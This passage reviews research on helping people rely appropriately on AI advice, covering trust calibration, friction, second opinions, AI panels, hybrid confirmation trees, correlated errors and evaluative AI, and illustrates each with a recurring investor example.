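Pauses had mixed results. A 10-second pause after the advice appeared made people more accurate when their trust was high. When their trust was low, a 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking did nothing useful. (The message was also untrue, because the AI was not doing any extra reasoning.)

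These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each. Some people also had many more moments of extreme trust than others, so they had more influence on the results. When Srinivasan and Thomason weighted people equally, most of these comparisons had fewer than ten usable participants.

### How could a system know that trust is too high?

All these questions had fixed answers, and people learned the answer every time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings lack this feedback. They also relied on people to report their own trust. When they tried to infer it from behaviour instead, none of their five methods reliably identified when trust was high or low.

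Even these methods mostly needed to know whether the AI had been right. One of them updates its estimate of trust, $\tau$, after each question:

$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $r$ sets how much the latest result counts. Suppose the investor's AI is always right 60% of the time, $r$ is 0.2, and the estimate stands at its long-run average of 0.2. A chance run of five correct forecasts would raise it to 0.74. This may well be a fair guess at her trust, since a winning streak would probably raise that as well. But the estimate doesn't measure how much trust the AI deserves, which hasn't changed.

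Whether a trust rating above 8 is too high depends on how accurate the AI is and how accurate the person is without it. Srinivasan and Thomason concede that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. In their experiments, the calibrated AI was right 71% of the time, members of the public 67% and doctors 74%, so almost nobody had good reason to follow it, or ignore it, on every question. By contrast, an investor who guesses at random and has an AI that is right 60% of the time has good reason to follow it every week.

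When outcomes are unpredictable, it might work better to ask an investor what she expects. An app could ask how many of the AI's next ten forecasts will come true. If she says nine, but only 60 of its last 100 similar forecasts came true, she expects too much of the AI, and the app can detect this without knowing next week's price. The app should then show her the record rather than argue against the current forecast. A language model can always write a plausible reason why a share might fall, and if that persuaded her to drop a forecast that was better than her own guess, her decision would get worse. Seeing the record should lead her to bet less, but still in the direction the AI forecast. This approach would need a few dozen past forecasts made in similar conditions, and it remains untested.

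### Choosing which forecasts to slow down

A designer could also decide when to add friction based on the forecast instead of the person. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective friction. The system always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag when the prediction's entropy passes a threshold. They compare this with abstention in lending and in assessing the risk of reoffending, where the outcome hasn't happened yet. They point out that an official who has to decide without the prediction can't foresee the outcome any better than the model can. They think a flag is easier to defend under British discrimination law than withholding the prediction, but consider its effect on the quality of decisions uncertain.

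Entropy is a poor trigger for warnings in a noisy market. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the system would flag every forecast between about 32% and 68%, which could include nearly all of the investor's. If nearly every forecast carries a warning, the warnings can't help her choose between them, and she would soon stop reading them. *Who Does What?* reports that some researchers have found cognitive forcing can increase people's deference to machines, and connects this problem with "alert fatigue" among doctors.

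Pauses and other added effort belong on decisions where the person may know better than the AI, which are not necessarily the ones where the AI is unsure. In the earlier example of 100 shares, an investor who always follows the AI makes 64 right decisions on average. If she overrules it on the 40 shares with takeover rumours, where it is usually wrong, she averages 72. Suppose a pause makes her overrule a random half of the forecasts it applies to. She will then average 50 right decisions if it applies to all 100 shares, and 68 if it applies only to the 40. If the pause also reminds her of the rumours, so that she overrules all 40 forecasts, she will average 72.

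As with deferral, the AI would need some sign of the rumours in its own data, and it would have to interrupt rarely. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) similarly proposed that designers save the most effective forcing for the small share of cases where it would substantially improve the decision. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) develops a related policy for an assistant that estimates how well the user would do alone and weighs the benefit of speaking up against the risk that the user will switch it off. The policy did better than always or never helping, but only in simulations.

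Selective friction can also burden some groups unfairly. Sargeant and colleagues warn that lenders often have less data on groups they used to turn away, so a model will be less certain about those applicants and flag them more often. One applicant could then get a quick answer while another who is equally likely to repay faces a longer review.

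## Several opinions and independent judgements

A pause gives the investor more time with the same forecast. She could instead get another opinion, from a fellow investor or a second AI tool. She could then look at all the opinions and decide for herself. Alternatively, people and AI systems could judge without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote would combine those answers.

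Both approaches assume that the extra opinions contain something the first one lacks. Three tools given the same summary of a company's results may all make the same mistake. If the investor sees all the opinions, she must also weigh them sensibly. A fixed rule weighs them for her, but it works only if the people who contribute are good enough at the task without help.

### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, introduce the idea with the example of an investor who checks an AI's recommendation against a Reddit forum. Their three experiments instead asked participants whether film reviews were positive or negative, which is easier to score. Participants saw the AI's answer straight away, and it was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

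In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another crowd worker's answer. These second opinions made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but reject more of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't change detectably. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinion agreed, people relied on the AI no more than they would have without a second opinion.

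Some of the second opinions were poor. Lu and colleagues chose the crowd workers by how often they agreed with the AI, and workers in one group agreed with it on only about 6 of the 20 reviews. Because the AI was right on 15 reviews, these workers could have been right on at most about 11. Their disagreement was weak evidence against the AI, but participants still moved away from its answer.

The second experiment, with 516 people, produced the same trade-off whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. People in two of the four groups given second opinions were significantly less accurate than people given none.

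In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinions or could click a button to get one. Overall, the button produced much the same trade-off. People who used it at least once accepted fewer wrong answers than similar people who had no button, without rejecting more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to click, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

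### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* comes closer to the investor's problem, because two of its three tasks were to predict what someone would do: whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. The third task was to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the first of its two studies, 260 people each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right on 70% of the cases.

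People with three advisers did better than people with one on the income task (73.7% correct, compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% correct, compared with 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the advisers had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote would have been right 78.4% of the time with three advisers and 83.7% with five. But they were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

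When all three advisers on the panel disagreed with a participant's first prediction about reoffending, the participant switched 56% of the time, compared with 28% when only two disagreed. The study treats the higher rate as over-reliance, since participants also abandoned more correct predictions when the panel was unanimous. But a unanimous panel is normally more likely to be right than a divided one, so it makes sense to follow it more often.

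People seem to have used little besides the vote count. On the reoffending task, they scored 0.54 for AI reliance and 0.42 for self-reliance when the panel was unanimous, a total of 0.96. When the panel was divided, the total was 1.06. Totals this close to 1 mean that people barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

When a panel of five split three to two, seeing the advice did not significantly improve performance on any task. The study attributes this to confusion, but a narrow majority among such similar advisers may also provide very little information.

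### Splitting one recommendation into parts

A single AI can also give what look like several opinions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an overall recommendation from GPT-5.1. Some also saw two separate predictions, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications, such as mileage and age. Some also saw written explanations.

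| What people saw | Right decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate predictions | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by about three percentage points. The separate predictions raised it by about two, which was not statistically significant. Neither made people better at rejecting wrong advice. People became more accurate mostly because they accepted more of the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time, and they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all of it.

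Seeing the separate predictions changed people's behaviour only when the predictions agreed. In those cases, people who saw them accepted 80% of the right advice, compared with 71% for people who didn't, but rejected only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5%.

Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the overall recommendation was equally accurate whether or not the two predictions agreed. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement between two sources is usually a good sign. But both predictions came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake about a car whether it used the photographs or the specifications. The investor would face a similar problem if one AI gave her a forecast based on the company's results and another based on the news.

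Experts had already judged the car prices, so these were hard questions with fixed answers.

### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people should not see the AI's answer at all. Their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
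2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement is final.

Every final answer therefore has the support of at least one person, but nobody has to decide whether to follow the AI. In a two-stage process, by contrast, the person who gave the first answer has to decide whether to change it.

The procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but it needs the second person only when the first two judges disagree. Suppose that each person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, and that all three make their mistakes independently. The chance that the final answer is right is then

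$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. In the third term, only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

If people and the AI are each right 70% of the time, this gives $0.49 + 0.147 + 0.147 = 0.784$. If people's accuracy falls to 60% and the AI's stays at 70%, it gives $0.42 + 0.108 + 0.168 = 0.696$, which is slightly worse than using the AI alone.

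The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. The procedure therefore does better than the AI alone if two people are more often right together against it than wrong together against it, which means

$$\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2 > \frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}}$$

Suppose two equally accurate people and an AI judge independently, and the majority decides. If the AI is right 70% of the time, each person has to be right more than 60.4% of the time for the majority to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. With an AI that forecasts share prices correctly 60% of the time, two investors would each have to be right just over 55% of the time, which may be too much to expect.

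### Testing the tree on old data

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and used the answers the two had given without AI to work out what the procedure would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions people made after seeing the AI's advice.

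The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Four of the data sets also included advice with explanations, under 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all of which involved fake hotel reviews. People could identify these reviews only 51% of the time without help.

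The tree did better mainly because people are slow to give up their first answers. When the AI was right and a person had disagreed with it, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. The tree did worse than people with advice when the AI was wrong, by about 12 percentage points, but the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree did better overall.

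This is good evidence that people waste useful advice, but the comparison favours the tree because it can use two people's judgements, while the person receiving advice works alone. In the five data sets where the same people judged cases with and without AI, the tree did worse than AI advice if the second person came from the least accurate third of participants.

Where people are close to guessing, accepting the AI's answers is a simpler remedy than adding another person. It would also be much more accurate in the hotel-review study, where the AI was right 87% of the time and the tree, by the formula, would be right about 70% of the time.

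Nine of the ten data sets involve questions with fixed answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The tenth concerns whether police would arrest offenders again within three years. The tree did better than AI advice there too, but one data set is limited evidence.

### When one event makes everyone wrong

The formula for the tree assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, but the reanalysed data suggest that they don't. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. These rates would be about the same if mistakes were independent, so cases that mislead an AI seem to mislead people too.

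Unpredictable outcomes create another problem. Suppose today's facts point to either a rise or a fall in a share price, but an unforeseeable event, such as a surprise interest rate change, sometimes reverses the outcome. Each judge reads the facts independently, but the event affects all of them at once. In the table, every judge is 70% accurate, and only the frequency of such events varies.

| Chance of a reversal | Chance that each judge reads the facts correctly | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy when the first person and the AI agree |
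|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 75% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 75.6% | 77.7% |
| 30% | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In the last row, everybody reads the facts perfectly, so another judge adds nothing. The investor and the AI always agree but are still wrong 30% of the time. If she assumed their mistakes were independent, she would believe their shared forecast had an 84.5% chance of being right and might bet far too much on it.

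### A guarantee when the AI's quality is unknown

The investor may not know how good the AI is, let alone how its mistakes relate to hers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when someone in this position can still be sure of gaining from the AI's forecasts. By a gain they mean only that she does better than she would alone, which doesn't mean that she does better than the AI.

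Their answer depends on covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A gain is guaranteed only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ is the outcome, such as next week's change in the share price.
- $\phi_H$ is the person's forecast and $\phi_{AI}$ is the AI's.
- $\delta$ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the outcome that she considers possible. It must be above zero, or she has no reason to use the AI.
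- $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible. Formally, it is the covariance of $\phi_H$ and $\phi_{AI}$ once the outcome is fixed.
- $\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)$ is the variance of her forecasts, and $\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)$ is the part of it that remains once the outcome is fixed, which is the noise in her forecasts.

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and her forecasts have a variance of 0.5. Byun and Wilder scale her forecasts so that, with no other information, her best prediction is the forecast itself. The covariance between her forecast and the outcome is then also 0.5, and the noise in her forecasts is $0.5 - 0.5^2/1 = 0.25$. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the limit is

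$$0.4 \times \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.2$$

so she can be sure of a gain only if the covariance of the errors is below 0.2.

In other words, the AI's forecasts have to covary more with the outcome than with her forecasts. The AI will then tend to forecast high when she has forecast too low, so she can correct her forecast by adding a small multiple of the AI's. At the limit in this example, both covariances are 0.4. She can measure how closely the AI's forecasts follow hers without waiting for outcomes, but she still has to assume a value for $\delta$.

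The guaranteed gain may be small. Without the AI, her expected squared error in this example is 0.5. If the covariance between her errors and the AI's is 0.1 and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 0.5, adding the best fixed multiple of the AI's forecast is guaranteed to reduce her expected squared error by only $(0.2-0.1)^2/0.5 = 0.02$. If the errors don't covary at all, the guaranteed reduction is 0.08. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, she could benefit from any information in its forecasts that hers lacked, even if their errors were strongly correlated.

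Noise that neither forecaster can predict makes their errors more alike, but it doesn't make the condition harder to meet. Suppose such noise raises the variance of the outcome from 1 to 2. The covariance of the errors rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because the same surprise makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction. But the limit also rises, from 0.2 to 0.3, so the guaranteed reduction in her squared error is still 0.02. Strongly correlated errors in a noisy market therefore don't prove that the AI has nothing to add.

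### How similar are people's and AI's errors?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation in two sets of forecasts. The first included 7,383 human forecasts on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second included people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The AI forecasts came from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

The errors of people and language models were positively correlated in both. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 for the survey experiments.

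The figure of 0.96 should be treated with caution, because even forecasters who know different things can have highly correlated errors on yes-or-no questions. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, for example, their errors will be identical whatever happens. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. An error that large suggests a problem with how the data were coded or scaled.

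A better test is whether adding the AI's forecasts to the human ones reduced the error. On ForecastBench, the human forecasts had an error of 0.154 after a statistical correction, and the error was still 0.154 when the AI's forecasts were added using Byun and Wilder's cautious rule. For the survey experiments, the same rule reduced the error by about 3%.

Byun and Wilder also tried prompts intended to make the AI's errors less like people's. Asking it to predict and correct human errors backfired on ForecastBench, where the correlation rose to 0.995. Asking for contrarian reasoning worked best, cutting the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench, although the combined error hardly changed. For the survey experiments, it lowered the correlation from 0.22 to -0.34, the only time a prompt made it negative.

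The AI's contrarian forecasts of the survey experiments were less accurate on their own than its ordinary forecasts, but they were more useful when combined with the human forecasts, reducing the error by about 6%. A developer who chose between the two prompts based only on the AI's accuracy would pick the one that helps people less.

### Do people notice the overlap?

Suppose the investor reads a summary of results and gives the share a 70% chance of rising. An AI reads the same summary and also says 70%. If she treats this as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds and arrive at about 84%, even though the AI has told her nothing new. She would have bought at 70% anyway, so the error doesn't change whether she buys, but it may lead her to buy too many shares.

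This mistake is the correlation neglect described earlier. According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about research at MIT, even the most capable AI won't make people more accurate if they don't realise that its advice repeats what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the press release, sets out when this mistake would make people worse at yes-or-no decisions than they would be alone.

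In their model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds the AI's evidence to hers with a weight of $\beta$, where 1 means full trust. A weak AI then makes her less accurate if

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

This can happen once the overlap exceeds one half if people fully trust the AI, but only above three quarters if they trust it half as much. Some distrust of the AI therefore protects people who double-count.

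However, double-counting shared evidence reduces accuracy only modestly in the model. If someone who is right 76% of the time alone fully trusts an AI that shares nine-tenths of its evidence with her, her accuracy falls to about 75% at worst, which happens when the AI is right 65% of the time. An AI that is right more than about 74% of the time improves her accuracy even though she double-counts. Double-counting could distort her confidence much more, as the example of the two 70% forecasts shows.

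Kong and colleagues also applied the model to 2,199 answers that 315 people gave to questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The data give little support to the warning in the press release. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI, and the overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. The data also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but not that they partly ignored it.

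The larger problem was that people relied too little on the AI, giving its evidence just over a quarter of the weight it deserved. They got 85% of the questions right with GPT-4o's help, while GPT-4o alone got 88%. These questions had fixed answers, and an investor and an AI that have both read the same few reports about a company probably share much more of their evidence than the people and GPT-4o did here.

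Earlier research gives better evidence of neglect. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically ignored correlation when combining several sources, and work by Eyster and Weizsäcker that found the same tendency in financial decisions. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, in which radiologists assessed X-rays with and without AI predictions. In some circumstances the predictions made their diagnoses worse, and Amin and colleagues connect this to radiologists treating the AI's prediction as separate from what they already knew. A diagnosis can be checked, though, so this experiment doesn't show how much people double-count when they forecast.

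Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people are missing. Making the AI more capable may not by itself reduce the overlap with what people already know. In their model, if the investor already has half of the available evidence, she will already have, on average, half of what the AI collects at random, however much it collects.

An app could attempt something similar without retraining the AI. It could ask the investor which reports she has read and show her how the AI's forecast changes when it also uses the ones she hasn't. If the forecast is 70% from the shared summary alone and still 70% after the AI reads three more reports, she would see that the extra reports gave her no reason to raise her own 70% to 84%. No study covered here has tested such a display.

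## Support that does not recommend an answer

A display like that would still start from the AI's forecast. Some researchers would rather start from the investor's own thinking. The AI would help her with the steps of the decision, such as gathering evidence and noticing what she has left out, and leave the conclusion to her. This differs from abstaining on selected cases or attaching an explanation to a recommendation.

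The approach assumes that people can weigh the evidence well enough without the AI's recommendation, and that the choice of what to show them doesn't push them towards an answer.

### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two hypothetical friends who give advice. Bluster always recommends a decision and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never recommends a decision. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

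Miller argues that most AI advisers recommend an answer and justify it, and that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against the options the user considers. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, and the tool highlights the three most likely. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). She can then check the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

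Evidence against an option may be more useful than evidence for it. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into numbers with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a fact $x$, it is

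$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the facts are independent, adding their weights is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose rises and falls are equally common, record orders are 1.5 times as common before a rise as before a fall, and weak cash flow is 0.8 times as common. Together, these facts make the odds of a rise 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. If the investor notices that the record orders belong to a competitor, she can remove them, which leaves odds of 0.8 to 1, or 44%. If she had seen only "rise, 55%", she wouldn't have known how far to adjust it.

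With only two outcomes, though, evidence for a rise is equally strong evidence against a fall, so anyone who adds up the weights can work out the recommendation the system left out.

### Diverting a flight

Suppose a flight is due to land in an hour, and an approaching storm may or may not close the airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built tools that would handle such a flight in two quite different ways.

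Pilots open the recommending tool once they have to divert, and enter the reason. It scores the nearby airports on criteria such as fuel, runway and weather, and recommends up to three. Yellow and red marks show which criteria an airport barely meets or fails. The pilots will probably start with the top airport and look for a reason to reject it, which Zhang and colleagues call backward reasoning.

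The other tool is on the screen throughout the flight. It marks possible problems at each airport but doesn't rank them. The pilots might notice that one airport has a wet runway and another a strong crosswind, and choose a backup before they know whether they will need it. This is forward reasoning, from the facts to a decision. If an engine then fails, the marks change, because a crosswind of 16 knots that hardly mattered before may now be critical.

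With either tool, the pilots still don't know what the storm will do, but the second helps them prepare for both possibilities. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) describes earlier interviews with eight pilots. The pilots said they always try to keep a valid plan B. They wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they didn't want to have to check every recommendation either.

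Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the tool on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the tool had no traffic data.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
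|---|---|
| Plain data | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The pilots who had no AI did best. Pilots made significantly worse decisions with recommendations than with plain data. Results with the two versions that gave hints were not significantly different from those with plain data, but they were not significantly better than those with recommendations either, since a gap of two or three pilots could easily be due to chance.

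Pilots given recommendations didn't decide faster than pilots given hints in any of the three scenarios. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who had hints followed by recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only recommendations, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). Many pilots in the faster group had already settled on Casablanca, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

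All the pilots accepted the hints, while 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. The pilots most valued having all the information in one place, which even the plain version provided.

Pilots could find out about the traffic at Hanover by asking air traffic control. The study is therefore about noticing what an AI has left out, like the investor's takeover rumours, rather than forecasting something nobody can know.

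### Evidence without a verdict

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled test of Miller's proposal. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high, and to say how likely each answer was.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
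| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

*The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better.*

Decisions improved with evidence on all three prices and took no longer. But the AI was wrong on half of the houses by design, which favours any method that makes people follow it less. Even if everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer found the right one, accuracy would rise by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fall by about 7 when it was right. Overall accuracy would then improve only if the AI were right less than about three-quarters of the time, by the rule used earlier for forcing designs. The scores were also poor in absolute terms, since someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored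 0.25, better than the average in any group.

The houses had recorded prices, so these were hard questions with fixed answers. The word puzzles in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) were also hard questions with fixed answers. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between people who had no AI, people who saw recommendations and people who could only explore the evidence. The last group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a bare recommendation.

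What did change was how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with a number from signal detection theory:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A $c$ of zero means the person has no bias toward accepting or rejecting themes, and a higher $c$ means more caution about accepting them. Recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change $c$ significantly.

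The baseline in Benk and Miller's model was 1.16, which is very cautious, so recommendations seem to have moved people closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Help with searching and planning

An AI can also help before there is any evidence to weigh. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, studied people who had to choose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time. A chatbot summarised their notes and asked what they still needed to know, but added no facts of its own.

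Quan and Chin ran two experiments with 54 people each. In the main experiment, people with the chatbot chose the better option about 18 percentage points more often than people without it. The benefit was greatest when important and trivial facts came in random order.

However, people with the chatbot also uncovered about nine more facts, each of which took three points off their score. Choosing the better option earned 50 points, so the extra accuracy gained them about 9 points on average, while the extra searching lost them about 28. A bonus for identifying the most valuable facts may have made up some of the difference.

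The uncertainty in this experiment was about where the useful facts were. The researchers fixed in advance which option was better, and they didn't compare the chatbot with one that made recommendations.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, using a task much closer to our investor's. They asked 21 people to build a diversified portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then added comments to their text.

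According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a shorter account of the study, people who wrote their own plans had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions, while people who received recommendations tended to blame the AI for results they didn't like. But the recommending assistant took less effort to use and offered more new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which approach they preferred.

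The study is small, but diversification is a sensible measure because anyone can judge it on the day of the decision. The study doesn't show which assistant would have made more money.

Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, likewise judged the preparation rather than the outcome. They asked 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an AI organised around a professional checklist that included each side's interests and the points it couldn't concede. The chatbot helped people cover more of what mattered, and the checklist version helped them cover still more. However, the checklist version did not improve their coverage of the risks in the deal they were proposing, and few people asked the AI to challenge its own analysis. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which people focused on what a decision aid named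 and overlooked what it left out.

### When "was the advice correct?" has no answer

If a plan can be good or bad regardless of its outcome, perhaps researchers should focus less on whether people trust the right advice. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue this in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* with the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The AI is right about the length, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head.

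Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.
2. Calibrating trust means matching it to how trustworthy the AI really is, so someone has to be able to tell when the AI is correct. A map can settle which path is shorter, but not which one will keep the hiker safe.
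3. The standard for judging the AI also has to stay put. Advice can change what a person wants, and so change the standard.
4. The options, goals and possible outcomes must be known before anyone asks whether to trust the advice.
5. "Small-world" problems meet these conditions. In "large-world" problems, the options, goals or outcomes are themselves unclear, so the conditions fail.
6. For large-world problems, calibrated trust is therefore too narrow an aim. AI should also help people work out what they want, what their options are and how to go about deciding.

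The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because researchers can check an AI's calibration over many past forecasts without knowing whether the latest one will come true. Next week's share price is unpredictable, but forecasting it is still a small-world question, since the possible outcomes are clear and the price will be known by the end of that week. Calibration remains a reasonable aim for such questions.

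The argument is stronger for the decisions around the forecast, such as whether the investor should buy shares at all, pay off a loan, or keep the money in case she wants to change careers. She may not know yet what she wants, and there is no record of a few hundred similar decisions to check the advice against.

Benk and Sokol respond to the objection that decision theory can already handle such problems, for example through the framework by Guo and colleagues described earlier. They say the framework assumes known payoffs and a settled set of options, which large-world problems lack. They would instead judge a decision by how well its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, and they don't offer a way to score such decisions. They don't reject trust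 calibration for well-defined problems.

### Does leaving out the answer make decisions worse?

Selected evidence can steer people as strongly as a recommendation. In the Hamburg scenario, the tool put red marks on airports with slightly wet runways, including Berlin, a good alternative. Pilots who considered the runways safe still found the marks hard to ignore. In a follow-up study by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house strongly supported a medium price. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Miller's own tool narrows seven diagnoses to three before the doctor has asked anything.

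Defenders can reply that the person stays in control, because she can ask about any option and ignore facts she considers irrelevant. Le and colleagues' main results partly support this, since people who saw evidence for every price agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw a recommendation. One pilot suggested limiting the tool to hard facts, such as wind and fuel, and leaving softer considerations to the crew.

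The extra time is a smaller problem. It was substantial in the word puzzles but undetectable in the house-price task. Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably require more mental effort, and suggests using it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. He thinks AI recommendations may still be best for decisions made in bulk.

The most serious objection to withholding the AI's forecast from our investor is that she may need it. Suppose the AI's forecasts are right 60% of the time, and she sees only the evidence behind them. If she reaches a different conclusion from the AI one time in five, and is no more likely to do so when the AI is wrong, her accuracy will be 56%, four percentage points lower than if she had followed the forecasts. Withholding the forecast could still help if she knows something the AI doesn't, such as the takeover rumours,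 and the evidence helps her see where that knowledge fits.

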